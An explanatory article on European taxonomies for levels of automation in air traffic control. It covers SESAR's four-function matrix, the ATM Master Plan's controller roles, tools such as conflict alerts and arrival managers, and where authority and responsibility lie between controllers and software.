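# European frameworks for levels of automation in air traffic control and for controllers' acceptance of it

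## How controllers work and who sets the rules for their tools

Air traffic control prevents collisions between aircraft and keeps the flow of traffic orderly. In Europe, licensed controllers provide it using radar, radio and a growing number of computer tools. Two bodies of European work deal with how much of this job software might take over, and on what terms. SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, published a taxonomy of automation levels in 2012 and has since set dates for reaching the higher ones. In the SHAPE project, the intergovernmental organisation Eurocontrol studied whether controllers would trust, accept and cope with automated tools.

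*Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control by the US National Research Council, defines automation as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. Under this definition, a device stops counting as automation over time. For example, nobody now thinks of a car's electric starter motor as automation, though it replaced a person with a crank.

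### One flight through a sector

Service providers divide their airspace into sectors, which the British provider NATS compares to a three-dimensional jigsaw in *A great relay race in the skies*. Two controllers normally run a sector together. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors, mainly by telephone, where and at what level each aircraft will enter and leave. The tactical controller, whom many centres call the executive controller, gives pilots their instructions by radio. Neither outranks the other unless local procedures provide for it, and each monitors the other's work.

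*Executive and Planner Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, uses an invented flight, IVB995, as its example. Before the aircraft arrives, the planning controller checks its data and route. The aircraft is at flight level 320 (roughly 32,000 feet), and its crew wants level 400. Another aircraft, ABC123, is already at level 400 and will leave the sector over the same point, so the planning controller sets an exit level of 380 for IVB995. Because a third aircraft, DJK0905, crosses the path of the climb at level 360, the planning controller advises the tactical controller to let IVB995 climb only to 340 at first.

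A few minutes later the crew of IVB995 calls in and the tactical controller clears the aircraft to 340. The tactical controller then notices that it is climbing fast, discusses a further climb with the planning controller, and asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up the rate. The pilot says it can, and the tactical controller clears it to 380. The tactical controller also sees that IVB995 and DJK0905 will diverge after the exit point, and asks the planning controller to arrange a direct route with the next sector. IVB995 takes the direct route once it is above DJK0905, and climbs to the level its crew wanted once it is safely apart from ABC123. The planning controller's first plan was already safe. Most of the later work improved it by using the climb rate and the pilot's answer, which nobody in the sector knew when the planning controller made the plan.

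The two controllers must always maintain at least the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between aircraft. The EU's rules of the air, published on EUR-Lex, set the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 and 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft closer than this vertically need horizontal separation instead, in time or distance along their tracks or by flying different routes. The service provider selects the minima for each portion of its airspace, and a public authority approves them. The minima include a good deal of margin. In an emergency, controllers may halve the vertical minimum if they tell the crews, according to SKYbrary's *Separation Standards*.

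The instruction to climb to 340 is a clearance, permission to proceed on stated terms. It identifies the aircraft and gives, as needed, the point where the permission ends, the route and the levels. When a controller gives a clearance by voice, the crew must read back the safety-related parts, always including levels, headings and speeds. The controller must listen and correct any mistake immediately. According to SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back*, if the controller misses a wrong readback, the error may go unnoticed until the display shows the aircraft departing from its clearance. Clearances sent as text over a data link need no spoken readback unless the provider requires one.

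Before IVB995 reaches another unit's airspace, the rules on EUR-Lex require the two units to coordinate. According to NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works*, which describes American practice, responsibility for separating the aircraft passes to the next controller during the hand-off, before the crew changes frequency. Controllers hand over responsibility many times a day, but to another licensed person with the same training who has agreed to take the aircraft.

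IVB995 kept the controller fairly busy, but an aircraft in mid-cruise with nothing in its way may need only two radio exchanges, one when it enters the sector and one when it leaves. Otherwise the controller just watches it. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes the en-route controller's routine as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. During the scan, the controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. Phone and radio calls interrupt this loop, which continues for an hour or two until the controller's break.

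### Three tools

When scanning, a controller who has settled on a picture of the traffic tends to look for information that fits it and can miss a developing conflict. Eurocontrol's *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* (2017) gives this as the reason for adding alerting logic that works independently of the controller.

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) uses radar tracks to predict whether two aircraft are about to come closer than the permitted minimum, and flags the pair on the controller's screen up to two minutes ahead. The controller decides how to resolve the conflict. STCA cannot cover an aircraft that does not report its altitude, and a sudden manoeuvre may leave too little time for a useful warning. Raising its sensitivity would bring more unwanted alerts, so Eurocontrol advises against expecting adequate warning of every relevant conflict. Eurocontrol classes STCA as a safety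 net, a function whose sole purpose is to catch what has gone wrong. Under its model policy, providers ignore the tool when calculating how much traffic a sector can take.

Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) is a planning tool. According to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), it projects aircraft paths up to 20 minutes ahead and shows the planning controller which pairs may come too close. It also identifies aircraft heading into restricted airspace, and pairs that will stay properly separated but block each other's room to climb or descend. Many versions let the controller try out an alternative path before choosing it. The planning controller can ignore a conflict that will not materialise, resolve it by changing an entry or exit condition, or leave it for the tactical controller. Unlike STCA, MTCD is meant to change how controllers work, by moving effort from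 last-minute radio instructions to earlier planning.

An arrival manager (AMAN) estimates when each inbound aircraft would land, proposes a landing sequence for the runway, and shows how much time each aircraft should lose or gain to fit that sequence. The controllers decide whether to absorb a delay of, say, four minutes by slowing the aircraft down, lengthening its path or putting it in a holding pattern. They can also change the sequence. Unlike the two conflict tools, an arrival manager proposes a solution as well as pointing to a problem.

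### Who has power over the tools

Eurocontrol had 41 member states in 2017, more than the EU has. Much of its work on tools is research. In a Eurocontrol paper on the MTCD field trials, Kauppinen, Brain and Moore (2002) described a programme that develops and prototypes decision tools, simulates them and then tests them with live traffic. MTCD moved through these stages slowly. Eurocontrol wrote operational requirements in 1998 and ran simulations in 1999 and 2000. After the field trials, it concluded that the tool needed further refinement before operational use. In September 2010 it announced specifications to help service providers put MTCD into operation. Eurocontrol also runs one control centre, at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. The centre does development work too. It was the lead contractor for *OpenCWP Service* (Schippers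 and Hendrickx, 2017), a software service definition independent of any one provider.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, Eurocontrol and the industry, manages research and maintains the European Air Traffic Management (ATM) Master Plan. Some of the research concerns particular tools. For the Joint Undertaking's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD) and conformance monitor tools*, researchers planned simulations at Southampton and Langen with functions for both planning and tactical controllers. In the current edition of the Master Plan, the Joint Undertaking lists ten deployment objectives for 2025 to 2035 and twelve research priorities, and aligns its automation strategy with the artificial intelligence roadmap of the EU's aviation safety agency. States and companies that endorse the plan "signal their commitment" to it, which is a political promise. Unless the European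 Commission writes some part of the plan into a regulation, its practical influence comes from research funding and its link to providers' investment planning.

The aviation safety agency, EASA, drafts the binding rules, and the Commission adopts them. One EASA draft would amend the common requirements for service providers, including the definition of the "accepting unit" that next takes control of an aircraft. EASA also reviews the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, and proposes which of them EU law should include. In one checklist, it proposes leaving out ICAO's definition of an aerodrome because EU law already had its own. Since 2023, EASA has also had the power to approve ground equipment, which includes certifying some systems that controllers use to separate aircraft.

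National service providers buy and operate the tools. France's DSNA, Switzerland's skyguide and Germany's DFS all supplied data for Eurocontrol's *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010), from different implementations of STCA. Thresholds, the airspace covered and the conditions for switching alerts off are local choices, so controllers using tools with the same name may see quite different things.

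The main binding document is the EU's Basic Regulation of 2018, which is at the top of the chart in *EU Legislation for ATM/ANS, Aerodromes & Drones* (2023), above more detailed Commission regulations. These include the rules of the air and Regulation 2017/373, which sets common requirements for providers and their oversight and is covered in SKYbrary's *Regulation 2017/373 Requirements for Providers of ATM/ANS and other ATM Network Functions* (2025). Below the regulations, EASA issues "acceptable means of compliance" and guidance material by its own decisions, as its *Easy Access Rules for Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA)* (2018) sets out. A provider may meet a rule by other means if it can demonstrate that they work.

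Eurocontrol's guidelines are advisory, although their wording can suggest otherwise. The STCA guidelines contain numbered requirements with the word "shall", but these bind only a provider that wants to claim compliance with the guidelines. Some of the content has a firmer basis, because Eurocontrol derived the procedural requirements from ICAO's procedures. An EU regulation of 2004, since repealed, also called for safety nets with agreed common performance characteristics, but the document describing such a net was voluntary.

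SHAPE is also advisory. Eurocontrol's human factors staff began the project in 2000, mindful that badly introduced cockpit automation had contributed to airliner accidents. Kelly (2003), *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, lists the seven interacting factors it set out to study: trust, situation awareness (the controller's grasp of the traffic), teams, skill requirements, recovery from system failure, workload and ageing. The document's cover states that its contents "are not mandatory". The British research organisation QinetiQ took on trust, situation awareness and teamwork, and the stated aim for trust was a level that matches the system's reliability. The project also produced questionnaires on workload, teamwork, situation awareness and trust for use in simulations and operational trials, which Eurocontrol revised in 2007, according to SKYbrary's *SHAPE*. Although the SHAPE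 guidance had no legal force, Eurocontrol repeated its warning against both mistrust and complacency fourteen years after Kelly, in its STCA guidelines, which cite the SHAPE document.

### Capability, authority and responsibility

Suppose an MTCD tool had flagged IVB995 and DJK0905 15 minutes before their paths crossed. The alert would be correct, because on a straight climb to its exit level, IVB995 could pass through level 360 too close to DJK0905. The planning controller would see the alert but take no action, because the first clearance would stop the climb at level 340 and the tactical controller would not clear IVB995 any higher without checking. This response is proper under the procedure SKYbrary describes.

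Capability is what a tool can do, and here the tool detected everything it should have. Authority is the right to start, choose, carry out or stop an action without someone else's approval. The tool has none, because it cannot change a clearance or oblige the planning controller to change one. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. It stays with the controllers, who must keep the two aircraft apart whether they used the alert or dismissed it. A better prediction algorithm would increase the tool's capability, but only a decision by whoever writes the procedures can change its authority or the controllers' responsibility.

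STCA gives the controller less freedom. When it sounds, the controller must assess the situation without delay and must act "if necessary" to preserve or restore separation. The controller may conclude that no action is needed. Eurocontrol uses the term "nuisance alert" for an alert that the software generated correctly under its rules but that is inappropriate in the circumstances. The tool still has no authority over the aircraft.

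Machines elsewhere in aviation do have authority. The National Research Council uses the word more narrowly, for the power to carry out functions that a human operator cannot override. Its example is the Airbus A320, whose software keeps the aircraft within flight limits that pilots can exceed only by switching off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the comparable limits are soft, meaning the crew can override them. The two approaches assign authority differently for the same broad purpose, and the software's capability does not determine which is better.

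European law also lets a controller hand responsibility for separation to a pilot, rather than a machine, in one narrow case. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, a flight may maintain its own separation if its pilot requests it and the pilot of the other aircraft agrees. The competent authority must have provided for the arrangement, which applies only in certain classes of airspace, by day, in good visibility, and for a specific portion of a climb or descent below 10,000 feet.

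## Classifying automation by function: the SESAR taxonomy

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles from a distance. They described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
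2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, and must then inform the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
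10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

This scale covers choosing and acting but not the steps before them. STCA suggests no action, so it would have to be placed at level 1 alongside a bare radar screen, even though it checks for conflicts continuously, which a controller cannot do.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) kept the ten-point scale for decisions and added one scale for information and another for carrying out an action. A system ranks higher on the information scale if, for example, it filters out irrelevant aircraft, converts positions and speeds into the time until two aircraft meet, or shows how certain its data are. The action scale has only two values, manual and automated. A controller who speaks a clearance is acting manually, while one who sends the computer's suggested clearance over a data link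 with one keystroke is using automation. The action scale applies only to the lower levels of decision automation, because the higher levels have no manual option.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens went further by separating acquiring information from analysing it. The other two of their four functions are choosing an action and carrying it out. Ferreira explains in *Understanding the Impact of Mediated Support on Human Performance* (2016) that each function corresponds to a stage in a simple model of how people process information. In a control centre, a radar tracking display helps with acquiring information, MTCD with analysing it, an arrival manager with choosing an action, and a data link with carrying it out.

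The advantage of rating each function separately is that a system can have a high level in one and a low level in another. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) point out in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* that, on a single scale, a system that makes most of the decision but leaves execution to a person has no clear level.

### How the SESAR project built its matrix

The four functions still needed their own levels. According to *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014), an article in Eurocontrol's magazine *HindSight*, the ten-point scale suited decisions but did not transfer easily to the other three functions. Luca Save, a human factors researcher, led SESAR project 16.05.01, which produced the new levels.

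Besides classifying automation, the project team looked for automation problems that might block parts of SESAR's planned way of operating, and wrote guidelines for avoiding them. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011), the team reviewed SESAR documents and earlier research, and interviewed operational and human factors experts. It then designed a template for recording examples of automation, with entries for the context, the task, the maturity of the system, the type of cooperation between human and machine, and the level of automation. The last entry required a scale that covered all four functions. The team used the template to compare its examples and derive design principles, each linked to the levels of automation it applied to.

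Save puts the number of examples at 26, from both aircraft and ground systems. The examples helped to shape the levels as well as illustrate them, so their fit with the scale is weak evidence that it would fit other systems. The team also ran a separate test application of the guidance, supervised by another SESAR project.

Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published the result as *Designing Human-Automation Interaction: a new level of Automation Taxonomy*, in a conference volume edited by de Waard, Brookhuis and colleagues (2012). The Level of Automation Taxonomy, or LOAT, is a matrix with one column per function. The levels run from 0 to 5 in columns A (acquiring information) and B (analysing it), from 0 to 6 in column C (choosing an action), and from 0 to 8 in column D (carrying it out).

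### The four columns

Ferreira reproduces the whole matrix. Column C matters most for the transfer of decisions to software, and its definitions amount to this:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Human decision making | The human generates the options, selects among them and decides every action. |
| C1 | Artefact-based decision making | The human does the same with the help of paper or another non-digital aid. |
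| C2 | Automated decision support | The system proposes one or more options. The human may take one of them or choose something else. |
| C3 | Rigid automated decision support | The system proposes one or more options. The human may only take one of them or ask for new ones. |
| C4 | Low-level automatic decision making | The system generates the options, decides on the action and informs the human. |
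| C5 | High-level automatic decision making | The system generates the options and decides. It informs the human only on request. |
| C6 | Full automatic decision making | The system generates the options and decides without informing the human. |

At C3 the human can no longer propose options but still chooses one, while from C4 onwards the system chooses. The levels above C4 differ in what the human is told about the decision.

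Save and Feuerberg allow C5 and C6 only in combination with level D5 or higher, where the system starts the action itself. The condition makes sense because people cannot be relied on to carry out a decision they have not been told about. C4 has no such condition, so a machine can make the decision at that level and leave a person to carry it out.

In column A, the human gathers information without any tool at A0 and with a low-tech aid such as paper at A1. A digital system helps from A2 upward, but at A2 the human still filters and highlights the information. At A3, the system combines data from several sources and filters them according to the user's settings. At A4 and A5, the designers fix the filtering criteria, which the user can see only at A4.

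Column B also begins with unaided mental work and paper. At B2 the system compares and combines information when the user asks. B3 adds alerts for results that need attention. At B4 the system does the analysis and raises alerts using parameters that the user has set in advance, and at B5 the designers set the parameters.

Column D is the longest:

| Level | How the action starts and runs | What the human can do meanwhile |
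|---|---|---|
| D0 | The human does everything manually. | Control everything |
| D1 | The human uses mechanical tools without software. | Control everything |
| D2 | The human starts each action. The system does part of it or gives guidance. | Control everything |
| D3 | The human starts a sequence and the system runs it. | Modify or interrupt it |
| D4 | The human starts a sequence and the system runs it. | Monitor all of it and interrupt it |
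| D5 | The system starts and runs the sequence. | Monitor all of it, and modify or interrupt it |
| D6 | The system starts and runs the sequence. | Monitor all of it and interrupt it |
| D7 | The system starts and runs the sequence. | Monitor part of it, with limited chances to interrupt |
| D8 | The system starts and runs the sequence. | Nothing until it has finished |

D5 ranks above D4 because the system starts the sequence. But a person can modify the sequence while it runs at D5 and cannot at D4, so human control does not fall steadily down this column. The same number also means different things in different columns. A4 describes a display whose filter settings the user can see but did not choose, while C4 describes a machine that makes decisions. Adding or averaging a system's four levels would therefore be meaningless.

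### A collision-avoidance manoeuvre

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) operates on board the aircraft, independently of controllers. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot to make a particular avoiding manoeuvre. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by following visual indications. Airbus developed a mode that connects TCAS to the autopilot, so that the autopilot, if already engaged, flies the manoeuvre itself.

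Save's article classifies both arrangements at C4 for decision, because TCAS works out the manoeuvre and informs the crew in either case. They differ in column D, which covers execution. When the pilot flies the manoeuvre, the system provides guidance, which is D2. When the autopilot flies it, as in the Airbus mode, the system starts and runs the manoeuvre while the crew can monitor and interrupt it, which is D6.

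In the new mode, the crew must still monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot, and must be ready to talk to air traffic control and take the necessary actions once TCAS announces that the conflict is over. The mode's level of automation is two steps below the top of the column. It is therefore wrong to say, as Save had heard people outside the cockpit do, that the mode takes the pilot out of the loop or eliminates pilot error.

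The C4 rating for the manual version makes sense only if the crew is expected to obey. A pilot who flies the manoeuvre by hand is physically able to do something else, and a single proposal that a person may reject belongs at C2. The expectation to obey comes from procedures and training, so someone who examined only the software could not tell whether its output was advice or a decision.

### Conflict detection on request or by alert

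The MTCD example concerns column B. Some functions work only when the controller asks, such as the what-if function for trying out a clearance. Others raise an alert as soon as the tool detects a conflict. Save ranks the on-request functions lower but gives neither kind a number. By the definitions, a what-if function fits B2. An automatic alert fits B4 if the user sets its parameters and B5 if the designers do.

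The unneeded alert about IVB995 and DJK0905 would have come from an automatic function. If the planning controller had instead asked about the clearance to level 340, the tool would have shown no conflict.

The SESAR team analysed validation reports on different MTCD tools and found that the higher level of automation gave better support in airspace of limited complexity. The lower level was the best compromise where many aircraft were climbing and descending. Flight path predictions are less accurate during a climb or descent, so the automatic functions produced more nuisance alerts there, which tended to make them less useful. The on-request functions still helped controllers detect conflicts.

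The result is plausible and fits the case of IVB995, whose fast climb surprised the controller. But the team compared different tools, which may have differed in more than their level of automation, and Save gives no alert rates. The finding supports matching the level of automation to the traffic, though it does not show how much traffic must be climbing or descending before the lower level becomes the better choice.

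### Loose and exact advice on arrivals

Both versions of the arrival manager in Save's comparison helped controllers choose an action. The first showed short codes on the aircraft's on-screen label. A "G" meant that the aircraft needed to gain two minutes or more, and "LL" that it needed to lose six minutes or more. The second gave a precise ground speed, such as 286, and the time when the aircraft should begin its descent.

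In principle, the exact version produced a more orderly and stable sequence if controllers followed it strictly. At the location in the team's example, they often could not, because of constraints imposed by the terrain and route layout. Controllers also could not always use a continuous descent, which would have been the most efficient profile.

The controllers there preferred the looser advice because it let them choose how to delay an aircraft by a few minutes. They could slow it down and keep it at its flight level until the normal start of descent, or bring it down early in stages. They could depart from the exact advice only by ignoring the tool altogether. With "LL", they could lose six minutes in an unusual way and still follow the advice. Save concludes that a provider who picks too high a level of automation may lose its benefit completely.

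The controllers' preference comes from one environment, and there was no measurement of how well the aircraft kept to the sequence. Exact advice might do better where continuous descents are routine.

The example also exposes a gap in the matrix. Save calls the exact version the higher level, but controllers using either version were free to do something else, so both fit the definition of C2. The levels in column C are based on how much choice the human has between options and don't account for how detailed an option is, which was what mattered to these controllers.

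### Why cockpit and ground automation differ

Save only partly agrees with the common view that aircraft are more automated than control centres. In the SESAR sample, most aircraft functions belonged to column D, including an autopilot following a programmed route, automatic brakes, and a function for keeping a set spacing behind another aircraft. Most ground functions belonged to columns A and B, including the combined display of several radars, STCA and MTCD.

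This is because much of a pilot's work is physically operating an aircraft, while controllers mainly monitor, plan and communicate. Most people recognise automation when a machine takes over a physical action. When controllers do act, they usually give an instruction to somebody else, who may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. The pilot's response therefore remains uncertain even if the controller's side of the exchange is automated.

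In columns A and B, ground systems were more advanced than airborne ones. The TCAS traffic display, for example, is much more limited than a controller's radar display, and pilots cannot use it to separate themselves from other traffic. Column C was more evenly divided between air and ground, although the ground functions were less mature and at lower levels. Most arrival managers gave advice that a controller could accept or ignore, while TCAS gave the pilot one specific action to take.

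These proportions come from only 26 functions, so they may not hold for aviation as a whole. The division of tasks between controllers and pilots may also change. The team looked at a cockpit function that uses position broadcasts from other aircraft to show pilots the traffic on the airport surface. Save expects such functions to let controllers delegate some tasks to pilots once there are procedures for them.

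### What a level describes

The matrix assigns levels to a tool's individual functions, although people commonly speak of the tool's level of automation. One MTCD product can contain both a what-if function and an automatic alert, which have different levels within the same column. Similarly, Ferreira describes a cockpit weather application that warns the crew of hazards along the route, which is analysis, and then proposes a diversion. The proposal is C2 by the definitions because the crew may replace the diversion with its own plan.

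A level therefore belongs to a function within a particular task, but it can also depend on how the equipment is being used at the time. In the autopilot example, the avoiding manoeuvre is at D6 if the autopilot is on when the advisory comes and at D2 if it is off, so the level of automation can change several times during a flight without any change to the aircraft's equipment. The matrix can classify each condition but cannot represent the switch between them.

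Ruscio and colleagues, who work on human factors at Airbus Defence and Space, count this among the weaknesses of existing frameworks. They also report that even experts can have trouble deciding which level applies. Their alternative, GALA, keeps the four functions and gives each the same six levels, from 0 (no support) to 5 (full automation). It includes a decision tree to help analysts choose a level.

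They use an arrival manager as their example and rate it A3 and B5 in normal conditions, because it collects the data and calculates the sequence largely by itself. Its advice to lose two minutes is C2, which in GALA means that the system preselects an option and the controller approves it or chooses another. Execution is D0, because the controller gives the instructions to the crew. They suggest that in heavier traffic the decision could rise to C3, where the preselected instruction takes effect unless the controller vetoes it in time. Execution could rise to D4, where the system sends the aircraft its arrival time and the controller can monitor and interrupt.

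Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives a person a short time to veto an action before the software carries it out. The SESAR matrix has no separate level for this. That is a substantial omission for air traffic control, where a veto period is one of the more obvious ways to give software some power to act.

A level in the SESAR matrix does not authorise the use of automation. D6 means that a human can interrupt the system, but it does not specify who allowed the system to start, in what traffic, or who is responsible for the outcome. The National Research Council's panel, by contrast, limited the use of its scales by recommending lower levels of decision automation for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences, so that decision can be more highly automated than a clearance, which the pilot may be unable to follow.

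Project 16.05.01 had no such regulatory role. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's report, it made no direct contribution to the Master Plan, to deployment or to standards, though the guidelines might later be useful input for standards. The Joint Undertaking now uses a similar name in the Master Plan, which can cause confusion, but the "levels of automation taxonomy" in its *Automation roadmap* is a separate, single scale for setting targets for whole systems.

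Sheridan also warned in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020), who were writing about automated cars.

### The objection about substitution

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods argued that a new machine changes how people work, and so changes the tasks that remain. They therefore rejected the idea, implied by a scale that runs from human to machine, that automation transfers a fixed set of tasks one at a time.

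Save agrees with them and sees this as a reason to have separate functions. Tools that help a controller watch an airport from a remote tower extend what a person can perceive, while automatic brakes replace something a person used to do, so one scale cannot sensibly cover both. Save also argues that complete replacement is rare in open systems such as air traffic control. Trams in street traffic normally have drivers. Driverless metros tend to run on isolated track behind platform doors, and even they need people to monitor them, if only remotely.

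This answers only part of the objection. The matrix separates kinds of help but leaves out the new work that automation creates. When the autopilot flies the avoiding manoeuvre, the crew has to supervise it, which they did not have to do when the pilot flew it by hand. The definition of D6 includes the crew's ability to monitor and interrupt, but no duty to do so. GALA goes a little further. At its second level of execution, the operator must be ready to intervene immediately at any time, and at the third, within a reasonable time when the system prompts them.

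Other researchers doubt that levels are much use to designers. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such frameworks help with highly automated systems, partly because researchers dispute how well the frameworks predict human performance. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies to similar criticism from the researcher David Kaber and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would address some of it. Ruscio and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but built a new framework because engineers designing an interface still have to work out what the person and the machine will each do.

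## Who may start, choose and stop an action

The SESAR matrix can describe one function of one tool in detail, but it does not summarise how automated a control centre is or should become. The European ATM Master Plan uses a single scale for that, and each level divides authority between controllers and software differently.

### The six levels of 2020

The 2020 edition of the Master Plan had six levels, built on the same four functions as the SESAR matrix:

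| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low automation | Helps to gather, exchange and analyse information. |
| 1 | Decision support | Also helps to select actions, for some tasks. |
| 2 | Task execution support | Also helps to carry out actions, for some tasks. The human always starts them. |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Helps with all four functions for most tasks, and can start actions for some. |
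| 4 | High automation | Helps with all four functions for all tasks, and can start actions for most. |
| 5 | Full automation | Performs all tasks in all conditions, with no human operator. |

The main difference is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, only a human can start an action, while from level 3 the software can start some actions without being asked. As a result, if a controller is busy on the telephone and does nothing, a clearance is delayed at level 2 but may go out unexamined at level 3.

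Levels 3 and 4 differ in how many tasks they cover. To tell them apart, an analyst needs an agreed list of tasks and a way of deciding what counts as "most" of them.

In 2019 and 2020, a task force of SESAR's Scientific Committee considered three long-term scenarios and held a workshop with more than 40 people. It preferred a human-centred system to autonomous control.

### Four roles for the controller

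The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) has no level without a human operator. The scale now stops at level 4, and its definitions describe how the controller and the software handle a decision instead of counting tasks. At level 0, the software gathers and analyses information and the controller decides everything. For each of the other levels, the Joint Undertaking names a role for the controller:

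| Level and role | Who proposes | Who selects | Who starts the action | Who can override | Who decides to change level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, enhanced decision-maker | Software, with several options or the full range of workable ones | Controller | Controller | Controller, who makes every decision anyway | No rule given |
| 2, director | Software, with the one solution it rates best | Controller, who approves it or devises another | Software, once the controller has approved | Controller, up to the moment of approval; no rule given after that | No rule given |
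| 3, supervisor | Software | Software | Software | Controller | Controller, who decides which aircraft or tasks the software handles |
| 4, safeguarder | Software | Software | Software | Controller, by intervening | Software asks to leave level 4; any intervention by the controller also ends it |

The Joint Undertaking rates the human operator's authority as full at levels 0 to 2, partial at level 3 and limited at level 4. It also pairs each level with one of EASA's levels of artificial intelligence, for cases where AI does the work.

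For example, when flight IVB995 needs to climb past DJK0905, software at level 1 might show that IVB995 could stop at flight level 340, turn away and keep climbing, or stay where it is for a while. The tactical controller would pick one option and issue the clearance. At level 2, the software would propose only its best solution, perhaps a climb to 340 now and to 380 after the crossing. If the controller approved, the software would send each clearance at the right time.

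At level 3, the software would choose and send the clearances itself. If the pilot had told the controller that IVB995 could keep up its fast climb, the controller might override the software and clear the aircraft to flight level 380 sooner. The Joint Undertaking expects controllers to override in such cases, when they know something about the operation that the software does not. At level 4, the software would act silently. The controller would then have little reason to talk to the crew and might never learn about the climb rate.

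The 2025 definitions also change the distinction between levels 2 and 3, which used to depend on who starts an action. The software now starts actions at level 2 as well, "when due and if safe", but only those the controller has approved. From level 3, it acts without approval unless the controller objects.

The words "if safe" give the software something close to a veto at level 2. If the controller approves a climb and the software calculates a minute later that the climb has become unsafe, the software would withhold the clearance. The Joint Undertaking gives no rule for a controller who disagrees. The controller could presumably give the clearance by radio, but the software might then be working from a plan the aircraft was no longer following.

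At level 3, the controller can have time to stop an action before it is due. This wait resembles the veto period that the SESAR matrix lacks, but it has no fixed length. The controller has plenty of time to object to a climb planned for ten minutes ahead, but may have almost none to object to an urgent turn.

The account of level 4 isn't fully consistent. In the definition, the software prompts the controller to supervise if it is outside its predefined scope (the tasks, traffic and conditions in which it may act by itself). In the description of the safeguarder's role, the software suggests a lower level when it is at risk of leaving that scope. A warning beforehand is much more useful to the person who has to take over than a request afterwards. The role description also has the human supervising throughout, which is hard to reconcile with software that acts silently and requests supervision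 only when needed.

The Joint Undertaking explains how a system leaves level 4 but does not specify who may authorise its return. The automation roadmap also does not specify who sets the predefined scope. This omission is serious because whoever sets the scope also decides how much authority the controllers lose.

### One number for a whole centre

In an imaginary control centre with fully automated handovers, software agrees the transfer conditions with the next centre, hands the aircraft over and sends the crew the new radio frequency. A controller is involved only if something goes wrong. The centre's MTCD tool highlights pairs of aircraft that may conflict, but controllers work out and issue every solution themselves. Under the 2025 definitions, the centre's handovers are at level 4 and its conflict resolution is at level 0.

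No single level of automation describes this centre well. Rating it at its lowest level, 0, would leave out the software that transfers aircraft without anyone's approval, while rating it at its highest, 4, would wrongly imply that software also separates the traffic. The average is 2, the level at which a controller approves the software's proposals, which no one in this centre does.

Counting tasks, as in the 2020 edition, doesn't help much. The software starts actions for some tasks, which suggests level 3, but it doesn't help choose or carry out actions for most of them, which rules it out. Counting actions could be worse. If the centre had 40 handovers and two conflicts in an hour, software would have performed 95% of the actions, even though controllers resolved every conflict.

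The SESAR matrix handles the case easily because it has separate entries for the handover function and the conflict functions. It also shows how unevenly the Master Plan levels are spaced. Levels 1 and 2 both belong at C2 in the decision column, since the controller may reject the software's options at either level. They differ in who carries out the action and in how many options the software offers, though the matrix does not record the number of options. Level 3, where the system decides and informs the human, corresponds roughly to C4, and level 4, where it decides without informing the human, to C5 or C6. No Master Plan level corresponds to C3, where the human has to choose from the system's options.

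The Joint Undertaking does not expect one number to cover every function and phase of flight. Its chart of the levels keeps the four functions as column headings, and its target for level 4 applies only to certain phases of flight. A single scale also makes it easier to coordinate investment by dozens of providers, who couldn't do much with a target of "B5, C4, D5". But anyone assessing the safety of a particular centre needs to know which task and conditions the number refers to.

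Even within one task, the level of automation can vary between aircraft. A supervisor at level 3 may give the software ten aircraft and keep two, then take one back when the weather changes. Lundberg, presenting the Joint Control Framework, argues that simple frameworks cannot model this kind of work, in which a human remains responsible for processes while delegating some of the control, and the delegation keeps changing.

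In a paper on training, Eurocontrol (2019) recommended carefully defining the allocation of functions, responsibility and authority. All three allocations must be able to change if a person or a system fails. The Master Plan scale covers functions and authority together but contains little on responsibility. The Joint Undertaking writes that humans and automation will "share responsibility" for safety and efficiency. However, software cannot be held accountable for an accident, so in practice its share must fall on somebody else, such as the designer or the service provider, and the roadmap does not specify whom.

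### Whether human decisions keep primacy

*Automation in the field of Air Traffic Management* (2015) states that the human decision must "always take primacy over a system", whatever the level of automation. The paper came from an informal working group of Airbus and three associations: ATCEUC, which coordinates European controllers' unions; the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots; and the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). The group considered human primacy especially important when people are recovering from an abnormal situation or working with degraded equipment.

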